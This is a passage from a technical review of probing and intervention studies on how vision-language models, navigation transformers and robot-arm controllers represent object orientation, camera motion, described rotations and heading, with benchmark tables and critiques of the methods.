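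The encoder probes can also miss information that the language model could use. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the score for the comparison with 90° falls from 38.4 at layer 8 to 22.2 at layer 16 and 13.4 at the last encoder layer, then rises to 27.2 in the final hidden state. Two features of the model could explain the rise. The language model receives features from earlier encoder levels through DeepStack, and it can compare individual patches, which the averages blur together.

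Fine-tuning better shows how much the encoder preserves. Wang and colleagues trained only the language side of Qwen3-VL-8B on rotated objects from other collections, leaving the encoder and projector unchanged. Accuracy on small, medium and large rotations rose from 40.7% to 85.2%, close to the human 88.9%. The adjusted score was about 78, far above that of any of the linear probes. The frozen encoder's output must therefore contain much more information about the size of a rotation than a linear probe can extract from averaged patches.

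### Why exact angles are harder here than in tilted pictures

The weak OR-Bench scores for exact azimuth rotation are compatible with the errors of one to three degrees that Gopinath and colleagues found for in-plane rotation, because the tests differ in two ways. Gopinath and colleagues tested their probes on pictures that were also in the training data at neighbouring angles, while the OR-Bench probes are tested on new objects. They also measured error in degrees, so mistaking 60° for 45° counts as an error of 15°, whereas OR-Bench marks it wrong, just as it would mistaking 60° for 180°.

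In-plane probes can also succeed on new shapes, as the handwritten characters showed, so that can't be the full explanation. Tilting a picture turns every line in it by the same angle, whatever the picture shows, but when an object turns about its vertical axis, the change in its outline depends on its shape. A sofa seen from the front becomes much narrower after 90°, and after 180° it has nearly its old outline but shows its back. A chair or a lamp changes differently. A probe would need to learn a rule that works across shapes, and with 243 pairs split into five parts, it has only about 22 training examples for each angle.

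### Left and right in street scenes

OR-Bench rotations have no sign, but the pedestrians and bicycles in Theodoridis and colleagues' driving scenes face either left or right. The researchers probed every layer and also asked each model which way the pedestrian or bicycle was moving. The table gives accuracies in per cent for objects 5 metres from the camera. Guessing scores 50%, and each accuracy for the models' answers is based on 100 images.

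| Model | Bicycle: last encoder layer | Bicycle: last token, last layer | Bicycle: answers | Pedestrian: last encoder layer | Pedestrian: last token, last layer | Pedestrian: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | 86.2 | 84.0 | 49 | 66.4 | 64.9 | 50 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 70.1 | 79.0 | 50 | 56.2 | 63.0 | 53 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 80.1 | 75.0 | 40 | 58.0 | 60.5 | 45 |
| VST-3B, fine-tuned | 81.5 | 85.5 | 49 | 67.4 | 62.6 | 50 |
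| VST-3B, with reinforcement learning | 82.0 | 87.0 | 38 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 50 |
| DriveFusionQA | 79.3 | 79.4 | 50 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 50 |

For a nearby bicycle, the direction is still present in the vector from which the model computes its answer, but no model answers better than chance. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure because the model has the information but doesn't connect it with the right word. Many scores are exactly 50%, which would fit models that nearly always name the same side. For pedestrians, the probes do so poorly that most of the problem seems to arise earlier, which the researchers call a perceptual failure.

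At 20 metres or more, probes decode the bicycle's direction at close to chance, even with separate averages for the left and right parts of the image. At 5 metres, the pedestrian's direction is somewhat decodable in the middle encoder layers, mainly in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, but becomes less so through the rest of the model. Additional training on spatial tasks in VST-3B and on driving in DriveFusionQA made little difference to these patterns.

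Another task in the same study, identifying which of a truck's blinkers was on, shows that the language model can work out left and right from the arrangement of patches. Encoder probes were close to chance when all patches were averaged, but within one or two middle layers of the language model, chance-corrected accuracy for nearby trucks jumped from about 10% to 90%. (The correction is the same as in adjusted balanced accuracy, except that scores below chance count as zero.) No such jump occurs for the direction in which something faces. The encoder's output retains some of the spatial layout needed to work out that direction, but the language model doesn't turn it into an explicit left or right.

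The models also seem to lack a shared representation of facing direction for bicycles and pedestrians. If they had one feature for "facing left", the probes for the two should rely on similar weights. The cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors at the last token was at most 0.20, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. Theodoridis and colleagues also tried to change the models' descriptions of a scene by adding probe directions to the activations. This worked for an object's presence and for the side of the road a pedestrian was on, but not for facing direction. The bicycle probe's high accuracy may therefore reflect details of how bicycles look from each side, rather than a general representation of left and right.

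### Joint angles and the ability to state a number

A model might encode an angle well but be bad at expressing it as a number. Shkolnikov (2026) tested this on the bending angles of the five fingers in photographs of hands. These are angles between bones rather than orientations, but estimating them also requires turning a picture into degrees. A linear probe with about 6,000 weights, trained on 6,400 photographs, predicted the angles from averaged features.

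The paper's main comparison is between errors of 6.1° for the probe, 20.0° for the best answer in text, and 6.5° after light fine-tuning, but each figure comes from a different model, as the table shows. "Direct" means the prompt contains no examples. LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices and keeping its original weights fixed, and here it used 2,000 photographs.

| Model | Probe | Text, direct | Text, with three examples | Text, after LoRA |
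|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 (encoder only) | 6.14° | | | |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.59° | | | 6.51° |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 7.28° | 39.3° | 20.0° | 7.45° |

Within Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the gap is between an error of 7.3° and one of 20.0°. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the error to 139.3°, because the model produced angles that no finger can reach.

Much of the gap has little to do with vision. Thumb angles have a standard deviation of about 5°, and the angles of the other fingers 13° to 16°. If the angles are roughly normally distributed, a program that ignored the photograph and always gave each finger's average angle would be off by only about 10°. The text answers before fine-tuning have twice that error, so fine-tuning could have halved it just by teaching the model which finger angles are typical. But the model learned more than that. Its fine-tuned answers explain 30% of the variation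 in the angles for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 40% for Gemma 3, while constant answers would explain none. The probes still did better, explaining 44% and 51%.

Shkolnikov interprets the result as a failure of training, in which the models encode the geometry but have not been trained to express it in text. The layer profiles broadly fit this interpretation. The probe's *R*² rises to about 0.55 in the later layers of vision encoders, but in Gemma 3's language model it falls from 0.505 at the start to 0.181 at the last layer. With LoRA, the drop is smaller, from 0.530 to 0.283.

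The angles can still reach the answer despite that decline. The probes used an average over tokens, with a prompt that asked the model to describe the hand. Fine-tuned Gemma 3 stated angles with an *R*² of 0.400, higher than a probe achieved on the averaged tokens in the last third of its layers. The model must have carried the information in a form that this probe misses. For example, attention may have moved it to the last token in earlier layers.

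Averaging patches also hid most of the head's tilt towards a shoulder when Shkolnikov probed the DINOv2 encoder for head pose, with four of 20 people held out for testing. The *R*² for tilt was 0.052 with averaged patches and 0.779 when the probe could learn how to weight them. The score for turning the head left or right rose from 0.668 to 0.958. (The scores with learned weights are somewhat optimistic, because Shkolnikov used the test set to decide when to stop training.) An encoder can therefore carry a signed turn very well, at least for a category as uniform as faces, even when a probe on averaged patches makes it look weak.

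### Camera motion: a signal that is weak from the start

A video from a camera panning right is the visual counterpart of an instruction to turn right, because the observer's heading changes in both. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could identify pans, upward and downward tilts, and zooms in short videos of otherwise static scenes. People were right 98% of the time. The models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 15.3%. Guessing would give 16.7%.

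They then probed Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 1,600 videos of four movements: zoom in, zoom out, pan left and pan right. No scene appeared in both the training and test videos. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Position | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 39.3% |
| Projector | 37.8% |
| Language model, layer 3 | 36.1% |
| Language model, layer 9 | 37.4% |
| Language model, layer 18 | 32.8% |
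| Language model, layer 26 | 34.2% |

Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that the encoder never represents camera motion in a linearly readable form. They contrast this with information about whether a video runs forwards or backwards, which is present in the encoder but mostly lost by a late layer of the language model. Probe accuracy falls from 73.1% to 53.0% (chance is 50%).

With 320 test videos, even 32.8% is unlikely to be chance, so the result is better described as weak than absent. The encoder's architecture offers a good explanation for the weakness. The encoder merges frames in pairs at the outset, and Sethuraman and colleagues found no attention between one pair and another. It therefore can't relate a view to what was visible a second earlier, and the language model has to work out anything that happens over longer times.

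The design of the probe is also a problem, particularly for pans. Sethuraman and colleagues made the pans by sliding a still picture sideways, so that whatever left one side of the frame re-entered on the other. Every frame therefore contains nearly the same patches in a shifted order. At the encoder and projector, they averaged over all positions within a frame before training the probe, which removes most of that order. A probe trained on these averages could hardly tell a left pan from a right pan, even if each patch vector were perfectly informative. Averaging doesn't explain everything, however, because accuracy would have been 75% if the probe had read the zooms easily and guessed only the direction of the pans.

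Sliding a picture also differs from rotating a camera. Near the centre of the image, a camera with focal length *f* that rotates at rate *ω* moves every point across the image at a speed of about *f* × *ω*. A camera that slides sideways at speed *v* moves a point at distance *Z* at a speed of *f* × *v*/*Z*. The two motions look alike if everything in the scene is equally far away. Only differences in depth reveal which one happened, because near points move faster than far ones when the camera slides but not when it rotates. The videos in the probing study have no differences in depth, so they test whether a model registers a sideways shift, not whether it can infer a change of heading. In a separate test with simple three-dimensional scenes and true rotations, the models' answers improved by only about two percentage points.

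### Models trained to hold a camera pose

Ordinary models seem to track the camera poorly, so some researchers have trained models to do it explicitly. In *Cambrian-P*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a video model to predict the camera's pose (its position and orientation) for every frame. They insert an extra token after each frame's visual tokens, and its hidden state can draw on that frame and all earlier ones. A small network with four attention layers turns the final hidden states at these tokens into nine numbers per frame: three for position, four for rotation and two for the field of view.

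The model expresses every pose relative to the first frame, so the horizontal part of the rotation is a heading. The four numbers for rotation form a quaternion. For a heading *h* with no tilt, two of them are zero and the others are cos(*h*/2) and sin(*h*/2), up to a choice of signs. A quaternion and its negative describe the same rotation, and the training targets always use the version whose first number isn't negative. The targets therefore have no jump at 0°, like sine and cosine targets, but they do jump at 180°.

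Training minimises the usual next-word prediction error plus 0.2 times the pose error. This did not work well at first. Video models usually take frames at fixed intervals, so each video always came with the same poses, which the model could memorise. Yang and colleagues therefore varied the choice of frames and added clips used only to train pose prediction.

On a benchmark about indoor videos, pose training raised the overall score from 69.2% to 73.7%. Scores rose from 82.0% to 89.5% on questions about relative direction, and from 38.7% to 52.6% on route planning, which was not among the training questions. On another benchmark, accuracy on the direction of camera movement rose from 67.7% to 87.7%.

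These gains evidently come from a change in how the model processes the ordinary visual tokens, not from reading a heading off the pose tokens. When Yang and colleagues left out the pose tokens during answering, the model scored 72.0% on the indoor benchmark, the same as with them, while a version without pose training scored 67.3%. It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to rotation. Training on rotation alone gave 69.7%, on position alone 70.7%, and on field of view alone 69.4%. Field of view has no direction, so rotation seems to have added little beyond the general benefit of an extra training task.

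The study shows that a standard language model can keep track of where a camera points if it is trained to, but not that ordinary models do so. In an ordinary model, a successful probe finds information that the model wasn't explicitly trained to encode. Here, the pose can be read from the tokens because Yang and colleagues trained the model to make it readable. They also adjusted the vision encoder during training, and the network that predicts the pose can combine information across frames. To find out how much pose information was already there, one would need to run a linear probe on the same model before pose training.

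An explicit pose is also not enough to make a model good at describing camera movements. *When Left Is Right?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models on three benchmarks that test this skill. Cambrian-P averaged 55.15%, and Qwen3.5, an ordinary vision-language model with 9 billion parameters, averaged 55.16%. Other models with geometric features scored 42% to 45%.

Cheng and colleagues argue that camera pose has to be combined with the visible motion of the scene, since a rotating camera, a sliding camera and a moving subject can produce similar images. They also argue that the language model has to learn to interpret both, because the right description depends on the question. For example, a camera that follows a walking person moves relative to the street but not relative to the person. Their model, CameraVLM, adds camera tokens and tokens for the motion of points across frames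 to Qwen3.5. They first train these additions on questions about the videos, along with poses and point tracks, while keeping the language model fixed, and then train everything together. CameraVLM's average score matches or surpasses those of people (80.4%) and GPT-6 Astra (81.6%).

GPT-6 Astra's score also limits how far we can generalize from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's weak results to current models. The best commercial systems can now identify camera movements about as well as people do, but outside researchers can't access their activations to probe them for a heading.

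## Whether hidden states update when a rotation of a seen object is described

A model can tell from a picture which way an object faces, but to tell which way it would face after a described rotation, the model has to update that information without a picture of the result. In one OR-Bench task, a model sees an object, reads a description of a rotation and chooses the resulting view from four options. Wang and colleagues found that nine open models averaged 28.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%.

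A score like this doesn't show whether the models misjudge the starting view, fail to apply the rotation, or apply it but fail to use the result. SpatialProbe is a set of tests that separates these possibilities. Yang, Yin and colleagues ran it on 18 open vision-language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo, Gemma and LLaVA families.

### Construction, operation and use

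Yang, Yin and colleagues ask whether a probe can read a spatial property of an object from the hidden states (construction), whether the hidden states change when the text describes a change to the object (operation), and whether the model's answer depends on those states (use).

For the second question, let *E*(*x*) be the hidden state for an object in picture *x*, and let *T*(*E*(*x*), *g*) be the hidden state for the same picture when the text also describes an operation *g*. A model that carries out the operation internally should satisfy

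*T*(*E*(*x*), *g*) ≈ *E*(*x*_g),

where *x*_g is a picture of the scene after the operation, which the model doesn't see. The two states need not match in every respect. The test is whether a probe can read the new value of the property from the left-hand side.

The pictures show simulated tabletops with a robot arm, seen from 15 camera viewpoints. They contain 256 objects in nine categories, as well as polycubes (shapes made of joined cubes). The questions are about position (left or right, near or far, above or below), orientation (which way an object or one of its parts faces) and geometry (whether two polycubes fit together without a rotation). There are 1,062 construction questions and 6,494 operation questions. The operations move an object by 10 to 40 cm or rotate it by 30°, 60°, 90° or 180° about one of three axes.

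The researchers took hidden states from the projector's output for the object, the object's visual tokens inside the language model, the object's name in the question, and the last token before the answer. For each of the last three sources, they tried 12 evenly spaced layers and kept the one with the best construction accuracy. They trained linear probes on objects that never occur in the test questions. Because the questions have different numbers of options, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 100, much as in the OR-Bench study. The table gives this normalised accuracy averaged over the 18 models.

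| | Position | Orientation | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projector output | 87.7 | 48.6 | 19.4 |
| Object's visual tokens | 93.9 | 58.1 | 19.6 |
| Object's name in the question | 86.1 | 52.4 | 4.9 |
| Last token | 84.5 | 54.0 | 4.3 |
| The models' answers | 51 | 15 | 0 |

Probes can thus read orientation at all four places, though the answers reflect only about a quarter of what a probe can read at the last token. The probes did much better on whole objects (67 to 82) than on parts such as a mug's handle (30 to 39). The hidden states also separate objects facing the camera from objects facing away by 11 to 21 standard deviations, but separate left-facing from right-facing objects by only 1 to 2. This is consistent with the trouble smaller models had with left and right in street scenes.

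Geometry is barely readable from the visual tokens, and what is readable has more to do with rotation than with shape. A probe on these tokens was right 70.8% of the time when two polycubes didn't fit because one was rotated, and 45.3% of the time when they didn't fit because of their shapes.

### One item and its controls

Suppose the picture shows a laptop whose screen faces left, and the text describes rotating it 180° about the vertical axis, so that the screen would face right. A second question uses the same picture but describes an operation that doesn't change the direction the screen faces, such as sliding the laptop across the table. The scene counts as a success only if the probe outputs "right" for the first question and "left" for the second. A probe whose output changes whenever the text mentions an operation on the laptop would fail.

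A probe might also get the right answer from the wording of the description alone. To measure how often this happens, Yang, Yin and colleagues replaced the object in both descriptions, so that, for example, a mug is rotated or slid while the laptop stays where it is. If the probe still reads "right" and then "left", the wording must be responsible. The forward score is the success rate when the laptop is described minus the rate of the same readings when the mug is described, in percentage points.

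They trained these probes on questions in which the text describes an operation on some other object, so the correct label was always the orientation visible in the picture. A probe trained on the forward questions could itself have learned the effect of the operation. They also scored only scenes in which a probe read the orientation correctly from real pictures of the scene before and after the operation, so the weak separation between left and right can't explain a low forward score.

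In the reverse test, the model is given both pictures and asked what happened between them. The inverse score is a probe's accuracy on this input minus the accuracy of a probe given only the more informative picture. The score covers 17 models and excludes LLaVA-1.5, which accepts only one picture at a time.

| | Forward: movement | Forward: rotation | Inverse: direction of movement | Inverse: rotation axis | Inverse: rotation sign | Inverse: rotation angle |
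|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector output | | | +43.3 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Object's visual tokens | +0.3 | +0.1 | +44.1 | +4.4 | +2.3 | +10.8 |
| Object's name in the question | +12.2 | +0.6 | +15.1 | +4.1 | −0.5 | +11.1 |
| Last token | +27.6 | +4.7 | +12.1 | +6.6 | +4.8 | +23.6 |

(The projector's output has no forward score because it never depends on the text. For the visual tokens, the researchers put the description before the picture so that these tokens could draw on it.)

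Describing a movement changes what a probe reads at the object's name and at the last token, but describing a rotation changes almost nothing. Yang, Yin and colleagues conclude that a described rotation updates no representation. This slightly overstates the result, since rotation scores +4.7 at the last token, though that is a small fraction of the score for movement. There is no sign that they chose the wrong layers, since the score for rotation stays near zero at all the other layers they tried.

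Even when the models are shown the result of a rotation, probes recover little about the rotation itself. At the object's name, the gain for the angle comes almost entirely from rotations of 30°, where the score is 39.3, compared with at most 3.5 for larger angles. This resembles the earlier result for pairs of turntable photographs, where linear probes could hardly tell larger angles apart.

### How the models answer instead

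Judging by their answers, the models seem to treat "rotated" as "turned around", whatever the angle. Yang, Yin and colleagues added a sentence to the question stating the starting orientation, for example that the laptop's screen faces left from the camera's perspective, so the model no longer had to judge it from the picture. Accuracy rose by 50.7 points on rotations of 180° but fell by 3.3 points on rotations of 90°. For 48.6% of the 90° questions, the models chose the direction opposite to the starting one.

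Describing a rotation shifts the hidden state at the object's name in almost exactly the same direction as describing a movement that leaves the answer unchanged (cosine similarity 0.998). The shift may thus indicate only that something happened to the object. However, if the researchers averaged the shift over questions with different outcomes, the parts specific to each outcome would have cancelled out. The near-zero forward score is better evidence that the new orientation is missing.

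To test whether the model uses this information, Yang, Yin and colleagues edited the part of a hidden state that distinguishes the possible answers. They averaged the hidden states of the training examples for each answer, then pushed the state towards the average for a different answer. Their sufficiency score is how much more often the model chose that answer than after a random edit of the same size. When no operation was described, the score was 14.8 points for an object's orientation at the projector's output and 36.9 for above versus below. It was below 2 points for the orientation of a part, although a probe can read that orientation with above-chance accuracy.

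After the text described an operation, the score for object orientation fell in all 18 models, to 4.9 points. Yang, Yin and colleagues infer that the models no longer use orientation to answer. The drop is hard to interpret, because the score counts only answers that match the edited direction. Suppose an edit makes a left-facing laptop seem to face the camera, and the text then describes a 180° rotation. A model that applies the rotation correctly will answer "away from the camera", and the edit will be scored as a failure. Counting correctly rotated answers as well would remove the ambiguity.

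They also removed the distinguishing part by replacing it with its average over all options. On the image side, this lowered accuracy by at most 6.4 points more than a random edit did, so the models can often answer correctly without it. Edits at the last token had a much stronger effect in every condition, with sufficiency scores of 12 to 50 points. The models act on a direction encoded at the last token, so the failure must arise before that point.

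The same weakness shows up when models control the simulated robot arm by choosing one action at a time. Of the 18 models, 17 got movements right more often than rotations. In each failed attempt, Yang, Yin and colleagues looked for the first mistake from which the model never recovered. Before mistakes of this kind that were wrong rotations, a probe could read the current orientation at least as well as before matched correct rotations (42.3% against 32.6%). But it could not predict the outcome of the rotation any better than was possible from the text of the action or the current orientation alone.

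### Where an update could still hide

Linear probes might miss an orientation encoded nonlinearly, so Yang, Yin and colleagues repeated the tests with small neural networks that had one hidden layer. The forward score for rotation stayed near zero, and these networks decoded geometry no better than the linear probes had.

A more serious limitation is that the probes were trained on hidden states for visible orientations. They can detect an imagined left-facing object only if the model encodes it in the same way as a visible one. A model might encode seen and inferred orientations separately, in which case the probes would detect only the visible orientation.

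The result for movement partly answers this, because the same kind of probe detected changes of position that the model never saw. But when an object is described as "moved to the left", the word "left" may already be the answer, and the model could simply attach it to the object. With "rotated by 90°", the model has to work out the new direction from the starting orientation. The movement result therefore doesn't guarantee that the probes would detect an orientation the model had worked out.

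The questions that state the starting orientation would be a better check. The models answer far more of these correctly when the rotation is 180°, so on many of them the new direction must affect the state at the last token. If a probe trained on visible orientations can decode the new direction there, its failure on the other questions is stronger evidence that the hidden states there don't update. If not, the near-zero scores may partly reflect a difference in how the models encode seen and inferred orientations.

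Researchers could also train probes on described rotations, pairing every starting orientation equally often with every quarter turn. As with the side and angle of a turn, a linear probe couldn't get all the cases right from separate features for the starting orientation and the rotation, so a perfect score would show that the network had combined them.

An update might also occur at a token that nobody probed, such as the end of the description or one of the answer options. In the robot experiment, probes at the last token of the action also detected no update. Since the models also answer the 90° questions badly, any update at another token evidently does little to improve their answers.

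### Predicting what an upside-down picture would show

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, tested a simpler operation, rotating a whole picture by 180° in the image plane. Their benchmark, RotOutBench, has 68 pictures whose meaning changes when turned upside down and 342 short strings such as "6b", which becomes "q9". For each item, they asked a model what it saw in the original, what it saw in the rotated version, and, given only the original, what it would see after the rotation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models.

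| | Pictures: original | Pictures: rotated | Pictures: predicted | Strings: original | Strings: rotated | Strings: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.9 | 41.2 | 8.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.1 | 58.8 | 17.7 | 93.3 | 94.7 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 73.5 | 57.4 | 25.0 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 2.3 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 69.1 | 57.4 | 26.5 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 6.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 66.2 | 47.1 | 14.7 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 2.1 |

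When the models could choose the rotated picture from four candidates, none of the nine did better than 26.5%, where guessing would give 25%.

Eight of the nine models scored no higher on strings than a model that always copied the original would. Copying is sometimes correct because the strings use only the characters b, d, p, q, 6 and 9, which turn into one another when rotated, so some strings, such as "69", are the same upside down. A model that always copied would be right for six of the 36 two-character strings and probably about three of the 100 four-character ones, or 2% to 3% overall.

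For the same reason, reading the "rotated" strings does not test whether the models can read upside-down text. A picture of "6b" turned by 180° looks like an ordinary picture of "q9". The high scores show that the models could read both strings, but not that they recognised one as a rotation of the other.

Six of the models also failed when Wang, Liu and colleagues gave them the strings as plain text, predicting at most 3.2% correctly, so the trouble with strings doesn't come mainly from vision. Explaining that a rotation reverses the order and replaces each character with its rotated counterpart didn't help. In the published examples, the models often reversed the order but left the characters unchanged, turning "6b" into "b6". A language model has to know the shape of each character to rotate it, so these failures may reflect poor knowledge of letter shapes more than difficulty with rotation.

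Wang, Liu and colleagues also examined the hidden states of Qwen3.5-VL-9B as it predicted rotated strings. They compared the state at the answer position with the states from three other conditions. The closest match was the state when the model was given the rotated picture and told it had already been rotated. But in late layers, the scores for the next word favoured the original string. The researchers suggest that the model partly forms the rotated result and then reverts to the string shown in the picture.

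This would contradict the SpatialProbe result, but the comparison lacks a necessary control. The most similar condition also has the most in common with the prediction task, since both include a picture of a string and a question that mentions rotation by 180°. The other two conditions lack either the picture or the mention of rotation. The similarity may therefore come from the prompt. Showing that the state encodes the rotated string would require comparing it with a state produced by the same wording and the *original* picture.

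### When models can reason first

In both studies, the models answered almost immediately, with an option letter or a short string. A model that writes out its reasoning can write down the laptop's new direction and refer back to it, as it can with a heading. It could therefore answer correctly even if the hidden states at the original question show no update.

Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't always improve its answers much. Across the eight OR-Bench tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B's average score rose only from 46.8% to 47.1%, and InternVL3.5-8B's fell from 43.0% to 39.7%. However, most of these tasks require the model to estimate a rotation from photographs, and written reasoning can't easily correct an angle that the model misjudged at the start.

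Reasoning helps much more when the text describes everything. McCarty and Morales (*Artificial Phantasia*, 2025) adapted a test of mental imagery in which people imagine a capital D, rotate it 90° to the left and attach a J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. They gave 60 such items, without pictures, to language models and 100 people. Raters scored how well each answer fitted the intended shape, from 1 to 5. People averaged 2.85. GPT-5 scored 2.04 with minimal reasoning, 2.53 with low, 2.97 with medium and 3.35 with high. Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.65.

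The items also involve mirroring, joining shapes and naming the result, so the scores don't measure rotation alone. The best models of 2025 could solve problems of this kind better than people, but GPT-5 needed long reasoning to do so. The score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 3.13 to 2.77 when it generated an image at each step. All the open models did poorly, including Qwen3-VL, which scored 1.99, so nobody has been able to examine the hidden states of a model that does well on this test.

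Hidden states still matter when models reason in writing. Zhang and colleagues identified a direction in the hidden states that separates text from images, and removing it made multimodal models worse at mental rotation problems posed only in text. Something the models learned from training on images evidently contributes to their answers, but removing the direction could worsen performance even if it doesn't encode an angle.

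GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 54.2% of 48 tasks with the simulated robot arm, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25.0%, and the best of the 18 open models in 22.9%. The near-zero forward scores may therefore not hold for the strongest commercial systems. A researcher could have an open model reason about a described rotation and probe its hidden states at the object's name each time the name recurs. If the probe could read the new orientation before the model had written it down, that would show the internal update that was not found in the single-pass tests.

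## Direction in transformers trained to navigate or control robots

General-purpose models can do most of their work without tracking direction, so when a heading probe fails on one, it is hard to tell whether the method is flawed or the model does not encode heading. Networks trained to navigate or to move a robot arm need directions for nearly everything they do, which makes them useful for testing the method. Probes and interventions do find representations of direction in these networks. However, the task usually supplies the direction or rewards the network for computing it, and none of the networks has to add up left and right turns described in text.

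### A taxi network and its goal compass

The Manhattan network, which Beckmann and colleagues call TaxiGPT, provides the strongest evidence. A group led by Keyon Vafa trained it from scratch in 2024 on rides alone, with no ordinary text, using the architecture of the early language model GPT-2. Each ride is a sequence of tokens that gives the origin, the destination and then the moves, in eight compass directions. Because the destination comes before the moves, the direction of the goal helps to predict almost every move, whereas direction is useful far less often for predicting ordinary text.

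Beckmann and colleagues recorded hidden states on 6,000 rides and subtracted from each one the average state at the taxi's current intersection. Without this step, location could pass for direction, because a taxi at the southern tip of Manhattan has nearly all its possible goals to the north. They then sorted the states into 16 bins by goal bearing, each 22.5° wide, and averaged each bin. If *μ*_b is the average for bin *b*, measured from the mean of all the bins, and *θ*_b is the bearing at the bin's centre, two directions in the hidden states follow:

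*v*_cos = Σ cos(*θ*_b) *μ*_b and *v*_sin = Σ sin(*θ*_b) *μ*_b.

The two directions span a plane called the "goal compass". The angle of a hidden state's projection onto this plane is the predicted bearing.

This method produces a plane even from noise, so the evidence is the compass's accuracy on new rides. On 3,000 held-out rides, its median error at layer 16 is 18.1°, compared with 90° for guessing. Neighbouring compass moves are 45° apart.

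### Steering the taxi and removing the compass

In the steering experiment, Beckmann and colleagues replaced the encoded bearing at layer 15 before every move, for up to 12 legal moves, and compared the taxi's overall direction of travel with the direction they had chosen. The median deviation over 16 bearings was also 18.1°, apparently by coincidence, and the mean was 24.5°. A planner with a street map could have come within about 1°. The edit was strong, since the added vector was as long as the rest of the hidden state. Doubling the vector's length made the taxi follow the chosen direction much less closely.

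They also removed the compass plane at layer 18 and let the taxi drive for up to 128 moves. As a control, they removed a random plane instead. The table gives the percentage of rides that reached the goal.

| Shortest route to the goal | 3–6 moves | 7–11 moves | 12–17 moves | 18–32 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network unchanged | 100 | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Compass removed | 68 | 54 | 38 | 23 |
| Random plane removed | 100 | 100 | 98 | 94 |

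Without the compass, at least 99.5% of the moves were still legal. The network therefore encodes which streets the taxi can take separately from where the taxi has to go. A ride counted as successful if the taxi passed the goal at any point, so wandering may explain many of the successes at short distances.

These experiments don't show whether the plane encodes the direction of the goal or the direction in which the network is about to send the taxi. The two directions are similar on most rides, and steering would work in either case. Rides on which the streets force a long detour away from the goal would distinguish the two possibilities.

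The same study gives a reason not to choose directions for interventions by probe accuracy. In a smaller network trained on shortest routes, a linear probe identified the current intersection on held-out rides with 92.3% accuracy, while the simpler method of subtracting averages reached 53.9%. But when Beckmann and colleagues used the two methods to shift the taxi's encoded position, the probe's directions produced the right next move in 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the directions from averages.

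### Bearing and position without heading

The taxi in TaxiGPT doesn't face any particular direction, so the network never needs the kind of heading that Yang and colleagues' VRUBench probes test for. Training the same network on "left", "right" and "straight on" would force it to track heading, and researchers could then look for heading with the same analysis.

TaxiGPT keeps a running record of its position, a kind of updating that probes on pretrained models have mostly failed to find. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, the current intersection could be read from the hidden state with 99.8% accuracy. When Beckmann and colleagues erased position information from the earlier tokens, accuracy fell to 14.8%, but when they instead erased the record of past moves, it stayed at 99.0%. So the network relies mainly on its earlier position estimates rather than adding up all the moves each time. *Cognitive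 Maps in Language Models* (2025) also finds position in a transformer trained on spatial planning in grids, where the *R*² of a linear probe for the coordinates rises from 0.15 at layer 1 to about 0.93 at layer 8.

A network can develop a good compass before most intersections can be identified reliably from its hidden states. In one training run of a narrower 48-layer network, the compass error fell from 86.9° after 50 steps, which is close to chance, to 24.6° after 1,500 steps, when only 8.8% of intersections could be identified reliably. By the end of training, at step 300,000, that share had risen to 99.6%, but the compass error had fallen only to 18.3°. This makes sense geometrically, because an error of a few blocks barely changes the bearing of a distant goal.

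### The wrist of a robot arm

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines MolmoBot, a system closer to general-purpose models. MolmoBot controls a robot arm in simulated houses and has two parts, each with 36 layers. The first, a vision-language model, reads the instruction and the pictures from two cameras, one fixed and one on the wrist. The second, an action component, computes the movements using the vision-language model's hidden states and the arm's joint angles. The vision-language model doesn't receive the joint angles, so it has to infer the arm's pose from the pictures.

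Regressions predicted the hand's full three-dimensional orientation in houses they had not been trained on. The best *R*² was 0.87 in the action component, at layer 9, and 0.31 in the vision-language model, at layer 20. The action component's score is less impressive than it looks because the component receives the joint angles as input, and these completely determine the hand's orientation. The vision-language model encodes the orientation only weakly, but it extracted that information from pictures.

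The vision-language model encodes the hand's position much better, with an *R*² of 0.92. This resembles the general-purpose models in which probes found position but not orientation. Here, this is because the action component gets the orientation from the joints, so training does little to make the vision-language model work it out from the pictures.

The researchers turned the wrist joint through its whole range, from −172.8° to +172.8°, and kept the other joints still. The hidden states in the action component traced an open arc instead of a circle. The two ends of the arc were far apart, although the wrist orientations at those ends differ by only about 14°. The researchers attribute this to the joint's limits, which prevent it from completing a full turn.

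The input format could explain the arc equally well. The action component receives the joint angle as a plain number, so −172.8 and +172.8 are at opposite ends of the scale. When the researchers turned the simulated wrist a full circle past its limit, the pictures were the same as at the start, but the action component's hidden state did not return to its starting point. The vision-language model's state returned exactly, because its inputs were identical. Training a second model on the sine and cosine of the joint angle would show whether the joint limits have an effect apart from the input format.

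Two other robot models, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, also produced open arcs on a recording from a real robot. But the wrist in that recording turned only from −79° to +84°, less than half a circle, so even a perfectly circular code would have looked like an open arc.

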